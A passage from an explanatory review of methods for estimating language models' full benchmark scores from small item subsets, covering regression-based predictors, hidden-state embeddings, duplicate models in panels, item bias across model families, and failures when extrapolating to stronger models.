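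The second choice, q4, also shows a weakness of dividing relevance by redundancy. Item q2 is over four times as relevant as q4 and ranks lower only because it overlaps with q3. None of the six models showed any skill at q4, a yes-or-no question, and with so few models its small relevance could easily be due to chance. Subtracting redundancy from relevance would have put q2 second. But Bowyer and colleagues tried both rules, and division gave better predictions on real benchmarks.

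### Ridge and kernel ridge regression

The second step is to predict the full score from the coreset results. Ordinary linear regression would give each item a weight and add up the weights of the items that the target model solves. But a 10% coreset of MMLU-Pro has about 1,200 items and the panel has only 30 models, so infinitely many sets of weights reproduce all 30 scores exactly. Most of them would be useless for predicting a new model's score.

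Ridge regression solves this by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the squared weights. The penalty favours many small weights over a few large ones. Bowyer and colleagues set its strength by leaving out one panel model at a time and checking how well a regression fitted to the others predicts its score. Unlike the weights from clustering, regression weights can be negative, for example when stronger models tend to miss an item.

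Kernel ridge regression also takes combinations of items into account. It compares the target model with each panel model through a kernel, a measure of how similar their results are. For right and wrong answers, the version that worked best is

κ = (s + 1)²

where s is the number of coreset items that both models solved. If the target model shares three correct answers with one panel model and one with another, the kernel values are 16 and 4. The predicted score is the sum of these values, each multiplied by a coefficient for that panel model. The fitting procedure chooses the coefficients so that the formula predicts the panel's own scores well, again with a penalty against extreme solutions.

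The square adds terms for pairs of items. With two items, x₁ and x₂ are the target model's results (1 or 0), y₁ and y₂ are the panel model's, and s = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. The expansion of (s + 1)² includes the term 2x₁x₂y₁y₂. The product x₁x₂ is 1 only if the target model solves both items, so the regression can count solving both as more, or less, than the sum of solving each. A 5% coreset of MMLU-Pro has about 180,000 such pairs, but the regression can be computed without listing them, using only the 30 × 30 table of kernel values between panel models. Cubes and higher powers gave worse predictions, probably because they fit chance patterns in the panel.

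### Results with 30 panel models

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard and six from HELM. They chose the panels to cover the whole range of scores and repeated each test with five different panels. The table gives the leaderboard results for 30 panel models and coresets of 10%. Errors are root mean squared, in percentage points, which gives large misses extra weight.

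| Method | Error | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, kernel ridge | 1.93 | 0.835 | 8.2% |
| mRMR, ridge | 2.22 | 0.823 | 8.9% |
| Best of 10,000 random coresets, kernel ridge | 2.31 | 0.800 | 10.0% |
| gp-IRT | 2.35 | 0.796 | 10.2% |
| Random items, plain average | 3.54 | 0.770 | 11.5% |
| Anchor Points | 4.88 | 0.744 | 12.8% |

With 5% coresets, mRMR with kernel ridge again had the lowest error and the best ranking. It is also much faster than clustering or fitting IRT, and more likely to choose the same items when the panel changes. But its lead over simpler approaches is moderate. The method in the third row of the table tries 10,000 random coresets on part of the panel and keeps the best. It is a version of a baseline that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt proposed in their 2025 comparison of 11 methods, and its error is within 0.4 points of the lowest, even though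 it uses no theory of which items matter.

The result for Anchor Points is weaker evidence about the original method, because Bowyer and colleagues applied it to right and wrong answers instead of probabilities, and to coresets far larger than the 30 items it was designed for. Much of its weakness also seems to come from the second step, since replacing the weighted average with kernel ridge regression improved its predictions considerably. The same change improved gp-IRT.

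With only 15 panel models, mRMR did poorly and gp-IRT had the lowest errors, although it wasn't the best at ranking models. Fifteen models are too few to separate informative items from ones that match the full scores by luck, as q4 does in the toy table, so a broad selection that represents the whole benchmark is safer. A longer coreset doesn't help mRMR much here, because the advantage of kernel regression shrinks as the number of items grows relative to the number of panel models.

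The advantage also depends on the type of score. On two collections of document summaries with graded scores, mRMR was not consistently better than searching through random coresets. On four programming benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues chose items using the models' success rates on a single attempt, then predicted the chance of at least one success in up to 64 attempts. Anchor Points combined with ridge regression predicted this best for coresets of 10% and 15%. Items of medium difficulty on one attempt may be easy when a model has 64, so choosing them can become less useful for prediction.

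Yuan and colleagues choose a separate coreset for each target model. *Learning More from Less* (2026) fits a separate regression for each target model, using the share of the panel that solved each item.

### How close can two models be?

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured whether a short test can separate two particular models, which average error and rank correlation don't show. They sorted pairs of models by the difference between their full scores and counted how often a short test put each pair in the right order. Their summary figure is the smallest difference at which the order is right at least 80% of the time. They used up to 300 panel models and averaged over 50 random divisions of the models and items.

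With ten items, no method could consistently rank models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. The limits were 3 points on MMLU, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard and 6.5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anchor Points did far better than the other methods at this size. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a difference of 12.5 points and random selection needed 20. One reason is that ten equally weighted items allow only 11 different totals, so many pairs of models tie.

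These limits matter most for models of similar quality, which are often the ones people want to compare. Yauney and colleagues studied 32 models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. The scores differed by 5 points or less in 51% of the pairs, and no 25-item test could rank such pairs consistently. Even with 1,000 items, most methods could consistently rank only pairs that differed by at least 2 points, which excluded 21% of all pairs. The top model is easier to identify because it is usually far ahead of most of the others.

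Distinguishing models about 2 points apart often took as many as 250 items, and with that many items, random choice was competitive with the other methods. At 1,000 items, Anchor Points was the worst method. Each method chose from about 6,000 MMLU-Pro items, because Yauney and colleagues set aside the other half of the benchmark. Of the 1,000 groups that Anchor Points formed, 47% contained a single item, while the largest 100 groups held half of the 6,000 items. Much of the score therefore depended on about 100 items, each representing around 30 others.

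The results of Yauney and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Bowyer and colleagues, whose method clearly beat random items on coresets of several hundred items or more. But Yauney and colleagues didn't test mRMR or kernel ridge regression, and for tinyBenchmarks they used the weighted share without the IRT adjustment. Their study is good evidence that clustering adds little at 250 items, but it doesn't show the same for a better prediction formula.

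Random sampling is less attractive for agent benchmarks, in which a model works through long tasks with software tools, because these benchmarks are small. A sample of 250 tasks would be half of SWE-bench Verified. But very short tests predict the full score poorly. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), tests that kept 2% of the tasks, which would be ten for SWE-bench Verified, had mean errors as large as 22 points with Anchor Points and 19 points with BestRand, the study's own method.

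### Means, rankings and single items

Researchers can use the same item embedding to estimate a model's mean score, rank several models, or predict which items a model will solve. An embedding that works well for one of these tasks may not work well for the others.

Suppose a test of ten items has two groups of five, with one anchor each. A target model solves the anchor for group 1 and misses the anchor for group 2, so the method predicts that it will solve every item in group 1 and none in group 2.

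| | Predicted correct | Actually correct | Items predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Whole test | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The estimated score of 50% is exactly right, although four of the ten item predictions are wrong. The method overestimates the model by two items in group 1 and underestimates it by two in group 2, so the errors cancel. The score would not help someone find out where the model fails.

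A short test can rank two models correctly even when its score estimates are wrong, because an error shared by both models cancels when they are compared, even if it doesn't cancel across items. If two models have true scores of 60 and 55, estimates of 70 and 65 are both 10 points off but give the right order, while estimates of 57 and 58 are only 3 points off but give the wrong one. Yauney and colleagues found that, with 100 items from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points estimated scores less accurately than random items did but could separate models whose scores were closer together.

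*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) uses about 100 items from cheap benchmarks to predict how models will do on four expensive agent benchmarks. It fits one formula to estimate a model's score and another to compare two models. The first is a linear regression on the model's results on those items. The second is a logistic regression on the difference between the two models' results on each item, which predicts the probability that one model is better. In a test on 14 models, leaving out one at a time, the average error in the scores was under 4 points, but about 15% of the pairs were still in the wrong order.

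Estimating a model's overall score on a benchmark may not require item-level results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predict that score from the model's overall scores on other benchmarks, with a median error of 4.6 points.

Predicting single items is harder. For this, Vivek and colleagues used a second method that fits a straight line between the panel's probabilities on each item and those on its anchor. With ten panel models and ten anchors, it correctly predicted the target model's answer for 80% of items on average, but items in five of the six datasets have only two possible answers. Using 100 anchors raised the figure by only one percentage point. A much simpler method, which compares the target model with the panel on ten random items and then copies all the answers of the most similar panel model, reached 79%. The results also varied widely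 between target models, so a good average doesn't mean the predictions will be accurate for a particular model.

The item-level method also ranked models less accurately than the weighted score, with an average τ of 0.57 against 0.61. Vivek and colleagues suspect this is because the item-level method depends on the target model following the panel's fitted lines closely, while the weighted score only requires similar correlations between items.

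## How many models, and which ones

A new benchmark has results from only a few models. *Learning More from Less* tested how much a small panel increases the error in estimated scores. It varied the panel from 5 to 20 models on five benchmarks and estimated the other models' full scores from 30 items. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks. RepCore is the paper's own method.

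| Panel models | Anchor Points | gp-IRT | RepCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 15 | 9.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Thirty random items, which need no panel, gave an average error of about 6.2 points, so Anchor Points did worse than random selection at every panel size. Average error is a harsh test for a score meant only for ranking, but with ten panel models Anchor Points also ranked the targets worse than random items did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 against 0.85.

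The paper blames the records, because the right and wrong answers of so few models give many different items the same coordinates.

### Using what happens inside the models

RepCore, which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, keeps the panel small but takes more information from each model. It uses hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes internally on the way to an answer. The method has six steps:

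1. Run every panel model on the whole benchmark. For each item, save whether the answer was right, and the hidden state of the model's last layer at the end of the answer.
2. Translate the hidden states into a common form. They differ in length and meaning from model to model, so each model gets its own conversion to 4,096 numbers. A small neural network, the same for all models, then compresses these to 32.
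3. Train the conversions and the network together, so that a simple classifier can tell from the 32 numbers whether the model answered correctly.
4. Average each item's 32 numbers over the panel and scale the result to length 1. This is the item embedding.
5. Group the items by the angles between their embeddings, and choose the item closest to the centre of each group.
6. Run the target model on the chosen items. Fit a ridge regression that predicts its results from the share of the panel that solved each item, and use it to fill in the remaining items.

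Step 3 matters because hidden states also contain much information unrelated to success, such as the wording of the answer. On items held out of training, the classifier rated a right answer above a wrong one up to about 90% of the time.

With ten panel models and 50 items from GSM8K, the set of mathematics problems, the mean error was 3.2 points for RepCore, 3.4 for gp-IRT, 3.7 for random items and 14.4 for Anchor Points. (Elsewhere the paper gives 11.6 for Anchor Points in the same setting.) When the researchers clustered the raw records instead of the hidden states and kept the regression of step 6, the error was 4.4 points. Most of RepCore's improvement over Anchor Points therefore seems to come from the regression, as Bowyer and colleagues also found for Anchor Points. Still, RepCore needed the hidden states to beat random selection.

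On a 20-item test from BIG-Bench Hard, RepCore and gp-IRT had almost the same error in the total score, but RepCore predicted 71% of the individual results correctly and gp-IRT 63%. The advantage in total scores shrinks as the test gets longer. At 200 items, the average error was 2.1 points for both RepCore and gp-IRT, and 2.3 for randomly chosen items.

Using hidden states takes little extra time and storage. Saving them lengthened a panel model's run by 0.4%, the remaining computation took about eight minutes per benchmark, and the files took up at most 1.25 gigabytes. Access is a bigger obstacle, since companies that sell a model through an online service usually don't reveal its hidden states. Such a model can still be a target, because step 6 requires only its right and wrong answers.

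To test the effect of having closed models in the panel, the researchers hid the internal states of half the models and filled them in from open models with similar results. When they chose the hidden half at random, the average rank correlation fell only from 0.842 to 0.833. When they hid the models whose results differed most from the others', it fell to 0.805, slightly below gp-IRT's.

### Using the wrong answers

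Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, get more out of each model without looking inside it. They record how much probability the model gives to every option, including the wrong ones. Their starting point is the nominal response model, which psychometricians have used since 1972:

P(option k) = e^(aₖθ + cₖ) / (sum of the same expression over all options)

Here θ is again the model's ability, cₖ is the basic attractiveness of option k, and aₖ describes how that attractiveness changes with ability. In one science question, the correct answer is the Sun, and Saturn is a plausible wrong answer that reflects partial knowledge. A model that chooses Saturn may know more than one that chooses a less plausible option, although both score 0. Fei and colleagues add terms for habits unrelated to the question, such as a preference for option A.

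They fitted this to 189 models and 31,554 items. Knowing which wrong option a model preferred roughly doubled the information an item gave about ability. Even a ranking of the models based only on the wrong answers correlated at 0.94 with the ranking from all the data.

The approach requires multiple-choice questions and access to the models' option probabilities. Fei and colleagues also had to turn off step-by-step reasoning. The approach can't help with a yes-or-no question such as q4 in the toy table, because it has only one wrong answer.

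Running the same models several times also yields more data, but Takayama and Shimizu point out that it doesn't enlarge the panel. Repeated runs reduce the random variation in each model's results without showing how a different model would have done.

### Copies in the panel

A panel can contain the same model many times without anyone intending it. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, used 1,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard to examine whether MMLU measures a single ability. Of these, 869 were distinct checkpoints, meaning separately saved sets of trained weights, and they came from 50 combinations of base family and size. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the family of a single checkpoint, Qwen 2.5-7B, most of them made by further training or by averaging the weights of several models.

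The toy table shows how copies of a model affect the coordinates. Suppose someone uploads three copies of model D under new names, so the panel grows from six models to nine. Model D answers q3 and q5 correctly and misses q4.

| | Original six models | With three copies of D |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance, q3 to q4 | 2 | 5 |
| Manhattan distance, q3 to q5 | 4 | 4 |
| Correlation, q3 and q4 | 0.33 | 0 |
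| Correlation, q3 and q5 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Success rate of q4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Success rate of q5 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

By Manhattan distance, q3 is now closer to q5 than to q4. By correlation, it is equally close to both. Before, q4 and q5 were equally difficult, but now q4 looks much harder. These changes occur even though the questions are the same and the panel includes no new behaviour.

Copies pull the estimates of item difficulty towards whatever the copied model happens to get right, and a larger panel with the same proportion of copies has the same bias. Paquin and Jain consider the copies harmless for their item difficulties because so many models contribute to each one, which is a good argument about random noise but not about this bias. When they repeated one of their main analyses with the 869 distinct checkpoints, the correlations changed by at most 0.002, so exact duplicates had little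 effect on that result. The check is weaker evidence about the much greater overlap among the 869, which still represent only 50 combinations.

The simplest remedy is to keep one model from each set of copies. Another is to give each model m a weight wₘ and calculate the distance between items i and j as

d(i, j) = Σ wₘ |xₘᵢ − xₘⱼ|

where xₘᵢ is the model's score on item i. If D and its three copies each have a weight of 1/4 and the others a weight of 1, the distances in the toy table return to 2 and 4. Weighting is more useful than removal when the relatives aren't identical, because it keeps their small differences.

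Either remedy requires finding the copies, which model names don't always reveal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models from HELM. Two Llama models, one of which appears to be a version of the other with vision added, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, the figure was 99.87%, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

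Overall agreement is a poor test of whether two models are copies. Two models that each solve 95% of a benchmark must agree on at least 90% of the items, however unrelated they are. In the toy table, C and E have identical rows, but seven items are far too few to conclude they are the same model. Choosing the same wrong options is better evidence. Searching only for identical rows would miss some copies. Paquin and Jain found seven pairs of duplicate checkpoints whose MMLU scores were within 0.1% of each other but not always equal, and one pair was 11 places apart in the ranking.

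Relatives are sometimes worth keeping in the panel because they can be useful for prediction. Vivek and colleagues predicted a target model's answers by copying those of the most similar panel model. The copied answers matched the target's 74% of the time with 5 panel models and 84% with 50. Their anchor method improved less, from 76% to 82%. A larger panel probably helps the copying method because it is more likely to contain a close relative of the target. Someone who plans to test twenty further-trained versions of D therefore has good reason to keep the existing versions in the panel. For a map of what the items have in common, it is safer to give each line of descent about the same total weight.

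### How many independent models is a panel worth?

Models that aren't copies can still make many of the same mistakes. A formula from survey statistics, due to Kish, converts this overlap into an effective number of models:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The effective number falls from n when ρ is 0 to 1 when ρ is 1. The formula comes from the variance of an average. The share of n correlated models that solve an item has the same variance as the share would have with this smaller number of independent models.

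Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 items, the models decided how two sentences were related, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2. It was 2.3 and 2.5 on two other datasets. The first five models accounted for about 2.0 of the 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

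The formula treats all pairs of models as equally correlated, so Kohli also divided the number of models by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. This eigenvalue measures the strength of the main pattern the models share, and ranges from 1 when the models are uncorrelated to 9 when all nine are identical. It was 4.17, which again gives an effective number of 2.2.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, found a similar effective number, about 2.6, for 21 configurations of models and prompts. The average correlation between errors was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. The paper rightly concludes that a new family adds more than a new prompt, but even 21 configurations from 21 different families, with a correlation of 0.34 between them, would have an effective number of only 2.7.

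These figures describe panels that vote on an answer, and they understate how useful a panel is for describing items. Suppose three models solve 25, 50 and 75 of 100 items, and each solves every item the weaker ones solve. Their average correlation is 0.50, so the effective number is 1.5. But together they sort the items into four equal groups by difficulty, while three copies of one model would give only two groups. When the same items are hard for different models, the correlation partly reflects a real property of those items.

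Kohli tried to separate difficulty from dependence by shuffling each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the overlap. Difficulty for models could explain more, since Lalor and colleagues found that the two differ considerably. When a panel supplies coordinates, the effective number is best treated as a warning about averages such as success rates. The standard errors of IRT difficulties need the same caution, since Takayama and Shimizu note that their formula for them assumes independent models and that related models can violate this assumption.

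### The same mistakes from different developers

Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on HELM, where random choice would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, and random choice would give 13%. Sharing a developer raised agreement on the leaderboard by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

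*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

However, part of this agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong options attract anyone with partial knowledge, and some answer keys are wrong. Paquin and Jain matched 5,984 MMLU items to an expert review that had found errors in about 6% of them. Suppose two models each miss 10 of 100 questions, including the same 6 with wrong keys. If both give the true answer to these 6, they agree on at least 6 of their 10 "errors" without sharing any weakness. As models improve, items with wrong keys make up a growing share of what they miss.

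*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and the error was the difference between the probability and the outcome. These correlations probably overstate the dependence between the models, because an event nobody could have foreseen produces a large error in the same direction for every forecaster, including independent ones.

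Choosing one model from each major developer therefore doesn't guarantee a varied panel. Kim and colleagues' results suggest including weaker models as well as strong ones, since pairs of strong models overlap the most. *Learning More from Less* supports this. With 30-item tests, RepCore's average error was 9.2 points with a panel of the ten strongest models, 5.5 with the ten weakest, and 4.9 with a mixture. Very strong models solve most of the same items, so their records are nearly constant and can't separate the items.

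### Items that favour a family

In 2023, Vivek and colleagues tested whether relationships between items carry over from one model family to another. They took pairs of items whose probabilities were strongly correlated within one family, fitted a straight line to each pair, and used the line to predict another family's results. Lines fitted to BERT-type models, an older kind of language model that classifies text, predicted other families poorly. Lines fitted to all the families together had the lowest errors, which led to the advice to use a diverse panel.

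One film review shows the difference. Its author roots for two characters and likes them, "though perhaps it 's an emotion closer to pity", and the review is labeled positive. Among models that answered a written prompt, those that did better on another review tended to do worse on this one. The BERT-type models showed no such pattern. But Vivek and colleagues had trained the BERT-type models on each task, while the others had received only instructions, so the poor transfer could come from the training as much as from the type of model.

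In psychometrics, a standard way to check for this kind of problem is to test items for differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if test takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of solving it. The Mantel–Haenszel method compares the groups only within narrow bands of ability, because a difference in overall success rates may just mean that one group is more able.

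Suppose that in one band 80% of Llama models and 60% of Yi models solve an item. The odds of success are 4 to 1 for Llama and 1.5 to 1 for Yi, so the odds ratio is 2.7. The method combines the bands into a single ratio:

α = Σ(aₖdₖ / nₖ) / Σ(bₖcₖ / nₖ)

In band k, a and b are the numbers of Llama models that solve and miss the item, c and d are the corresponding numbers for Yi, and n is the total. A value of 1 means the item favours neither family.

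Paquin and Jain did this for all MMLU items, with ten ability bands and 319 Llama models as the reference group. They found moderate or large DIF in 30% of the items for Yi, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. Only 4,714 of the 14,042 items had negligible DIF in all three comparisons, so the other two thirds favoured or disadvantaged at least one of these families relative to Llama. The share was about 7 percentage points higher in science and mathematics than in the other subjects.

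These percentages are high, but copies may have inflated them. If most of the Solar group consists of further-trained versions of one base model, a single quirk of that model is counted many times and looks like strong statistical evidence. The results would then describe a few base models more than the families. Either way, an item's difficulty and its distance from other items depend on how many models of each kind are in the panel.

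Estimates of total scores are much less sensitive to this, because errors on single items partly cancel in a total, while on a map each one leaves an item misplaced. When *Learning More from Less* tested RepCore with panels from a single family, the average error with 30 items rose from 4.9 points to 5.7 or 5.8. The rank correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.85 for panels based mainly on Qwen and to 0.86 for those based mainly on Llama. (The paper's summary gives the last figure as 0.69, but its results for the individual benchmarks average 0.86.)

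Family effects can also arise when a benchmark's builders use a panel of models to choose its items. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, used a panel of models from five developers. This could lower the scores of the panel models, and of their relatives if they share the same weaknesses. To check, the builders repeated the selection without each developer's model and looked at whether its relatives scored higher. OpenAI's models did not (−0.014), and the gain for Google's (0.022) was within the noise. *M-GATE* still advises caution with the scores of all five families, and reports that the effect on xAI's models came entirely from relatives of the xAI model on the panel.

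### Why random halves agree

A common way to check a panel is to split it at random and compare the results. Paquin and Jain divided their 1,000 models into two groups of 500 and estimated the difficulty of every MMLU item separately in each. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), then gives an estimated reliability of 0.996 for the full panel.

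This is good evidence that another 1,000 models from the same leaderboard would give nearly the same difficulties, but not that models from a different population would. The 50 combinations of family and size have 20 models each on average, and a random split has about a one in 500,000 chance of putting all 20 models from such a group in the same half. Almost every large group therefore has models in both halves, often including copies of the same checkpoint.

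Suppose, as an extreme case, that a panel consists of two families with 500 models each. Every model in the first family solves item x and misses item y, and every model in the second does the opposite. Any random half of the panel contains about 250 models from each family, so x and y both have success rates of about 50% in each half, and the halves agree almost perfectly. But in a population made up only of the first family, the success rates would be 100% for x and 0% for y.

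Lalor and colleagues' 2019 results have the same pattern. Random halves of their human crowd agreed almost perfectly on item difficulty, but people and neural networks agreed less closely.

Paquin and Jain also split the models by age rather than at random. They estimated the difficulties separately from 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, and 606 more recent ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.832. Some of the drop comes from noise, since 99 models give less precise estimates, but noise alone would have left a correlation of about 0.967. After allowing for noise, the correlation is 0.86, so the two groups share only about three quarters of the variation in difficulty. The groups differ in age, family and ability at once, so it isn't clear from this result which matters most.

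Two panels of models could give every item the same difficulty but differ in which items the same models solve, so even a high correlation between difficulties doesn't check the rest of the coordinates. A more direct way to check a map is to build it twice, leaving out a different set of model families each time, and count how many of each item's nearest neighbours stay the same.

The general requirement is called measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) defines it as the property that items measure the same thing in different groups, and treats it as necessary for valid comparisons between them. Researchers test it by estimating the items' parameters separately in each group and checking whether they differ by more than chance. One weaker version requires an item's IRT discrimination to be the same in both groups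 but lets its difficulty differ. An item that meets only this weaker requirement separates strong models from weak ones equally well in each group, but its success rate in one group can't be used to predict its success rate in the other.

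## Testing a model unlike the panel

Every method that predicts a full score from a coreset assumes that if the panel responds similarly to two items, a target model's result on one can be used to estimate its result on the other. Yuan and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It is most plausible in interpolation, where the targets come from the same population as the panel, and less plausible in extrapolation, where the targets lie outside the panel's range. Testing a new frontier model usually involves extrapolation, because the model is stronger than those before it.

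The six-model toy table shows how the assumption can fail. This formula reproduces the total of every model from A to F exactly:

total = 2 + q2 + q3

Here q2 and q3 are the model's scores on those items. The constant 2 is one point for q1 plus one point for q4 and q5 together, since each model gets exactly one of those two right. Items q6 and q7 add no points.

Now suppose a stronger model, G, has learned chemistry and can really answer the yes-or-no questions, but knows no law. It solves q1 to q6 and misses q7, for a total of 6. The formula predicts 4, the most it can predict for any model. G earns two points on q4 and q5 instead of one, and one point on q6 and q7 instead of none. Checking the formula on A to F wouldn't reveal this problem, because its error on those models is zero.

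Clustering has a similar problem, because it keeps only one of q6 and q7. If it keeps q6, it counts both items as correct for G and estimates a total of 7. If it keeps q7, it counts both as incorrect and estimates 5.

### Items that no panel model solves

A record of zeros can be strong evidence about models like those in the panel. If n models drawn independently from a population all miss an item, we can be 95% confident that the share of the population that would solve it is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 39% for six models and 0.7% for 400. It applies only to that population, not to a stronger group of models. Records of all ones are less of a problem when testing a frontier model, because it will usually solve what all the weaker models solved.

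*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) shows how quickly such records can go out of date. It describes a set of turn-based puzzle games, each with at least six levels and no instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026.

The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with a human baseline, so it isn't the share of levels solved. The first level of each game is also deliberately easy, and random play sometimes completes it. But a panel of frontier models from March 2026 would probably have had almost all zeros on the later levels. Nobody could have used those records to tell harder levels from easier ones, or to choose a few levels to represent the rest.

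By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The zeros also depended partly on how the leaderboard ran the models. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in another setup, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI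 let it retain its reasoning and condense its history.

Adding one very strong model to the panel doesn't help distinguish the later levels if every model in the old panel fails them all and the new model solves them all. Each level's record gains a single 1, so the records remain identical. Only models that solve some of these levels and miss others can separate them. Runs of the same model at lower reasoning effort might help, since GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% on the standard setup at medium effort and 62.7% at the maximum. But those runs would show only which levels are hard for GPT-6 Astra.

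### Eleven methods on stronger targets

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured how much worse predictions become when the targets are stronger than the panel. They compared 11 methods of estimating a target's full score from its results on 50 items. They used 19 benchmarks: six from HELM, seven from the Open LLM Leaderboard, five from GLUE (an older collection of language tests), and ImageNet, a test of image recognition. The benchmarks had between 277 and 50,000 items. They report complete results for at least 84 models on each benchmark, although their appendix gives 83 for HELM.

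The experiments divided the models into a panel and targets in two ways. In the first, a randomly chosen 75% of the models formed the panel and the other 25% were the targets. In the second, the models were ranked by their full scores. The weakest 50% formed the panel, the top 30% were the targets, and the 20% in between were left out. Each experiment was repeated 100 times.

The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks. The last column is for stronger targets tested on 200 items instead of 50.

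| Method | How it works | Random split | Stronger targets | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Averages the results on random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random-Sampling-Learn | Fits a ridge regression to random items | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Random-Search-Learn | Does the same for 10,000 random coresets and keeps the best | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Lasso | Fits a regression that gives most items no weight | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
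| Double-Optimize | Chooses the items and their weights together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| PCA | Fills in missing results from a few common patterns | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Anchor-Points-Weighted | Takes a weighted average over cluster centres | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor-Points-Predictor | Fits a linear regression to cluster centres | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| p-IRT | Predicts the untested items with IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
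| gp-IRT | Mixes p-IRT with the weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | Corrects the average of random items | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

In the random split, regression on random items had an average of 37% less error per benchmark than random sampling. Searching through 10,000 coresets increased the reduction only to 42%. Learning how coreset results relate to the full score therefore mattered much more than choosing the items carefully.

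With stronger targets, Random-Search-Learn went from the best method on the random split to one of the worst. Its error rose from 2.7 to 12.8 points, and it did worse than random sampling on all 19 benchmarks. Only AIPW still beat random sampling on average, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. In a similar test with 30 panel models, Bowyer and colleagues also found that AIPW did best, random sampling came second, and every other method did worse.

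More items barely helped the regressions. Going from 50 to 200 items cut the error of random sampling from 4.6 to 2.0 points, but the error of Random-Sampling-Learn fell only from 13.6 to 11.1. An unlucky choice of items can't explain an error that large at 200 items. The learned relation between the coreset and the full score was wrong for these models, as 2 + q2 + q3 was wrong for model G.

The methods that held up better probably did so because their estimates aren't tied to the panel's scores. In a weighted average, a target that solves every coreset item gets 100%, however weak the panel was. An IRT formula can also assign a target a higher ability than any panel model has. A regression fitted to weak models is trained only on their total scores, so it tends to pull a strong target's estimate towards those scores.

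On ImageNet, when the panel covered all levels of accuracy, Random-Sampling-Learn more than halved the error of random sampling. When Zhang and colleagues limited the panel to models below 80% accuracy, the method still did better than random sampling on targets similar to the panel, but its predictions became much worse for more accurate targets. Such a regression may therefore suit a developer who is comparing variants of existing models, but not one who has just trained a model that may be the best so far.

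Zhang and colleagues also claim that random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method, even in the random split. Judging by their own averages, this is true for stronger targets, where 100 random items gave an error of 3.1 points and the best method, AIPW, gave 4.0 with 50. It is false in the random split, where 100 random items gave an error of 3.3 points and Random-Search-Learn gave 2.7 with 50.

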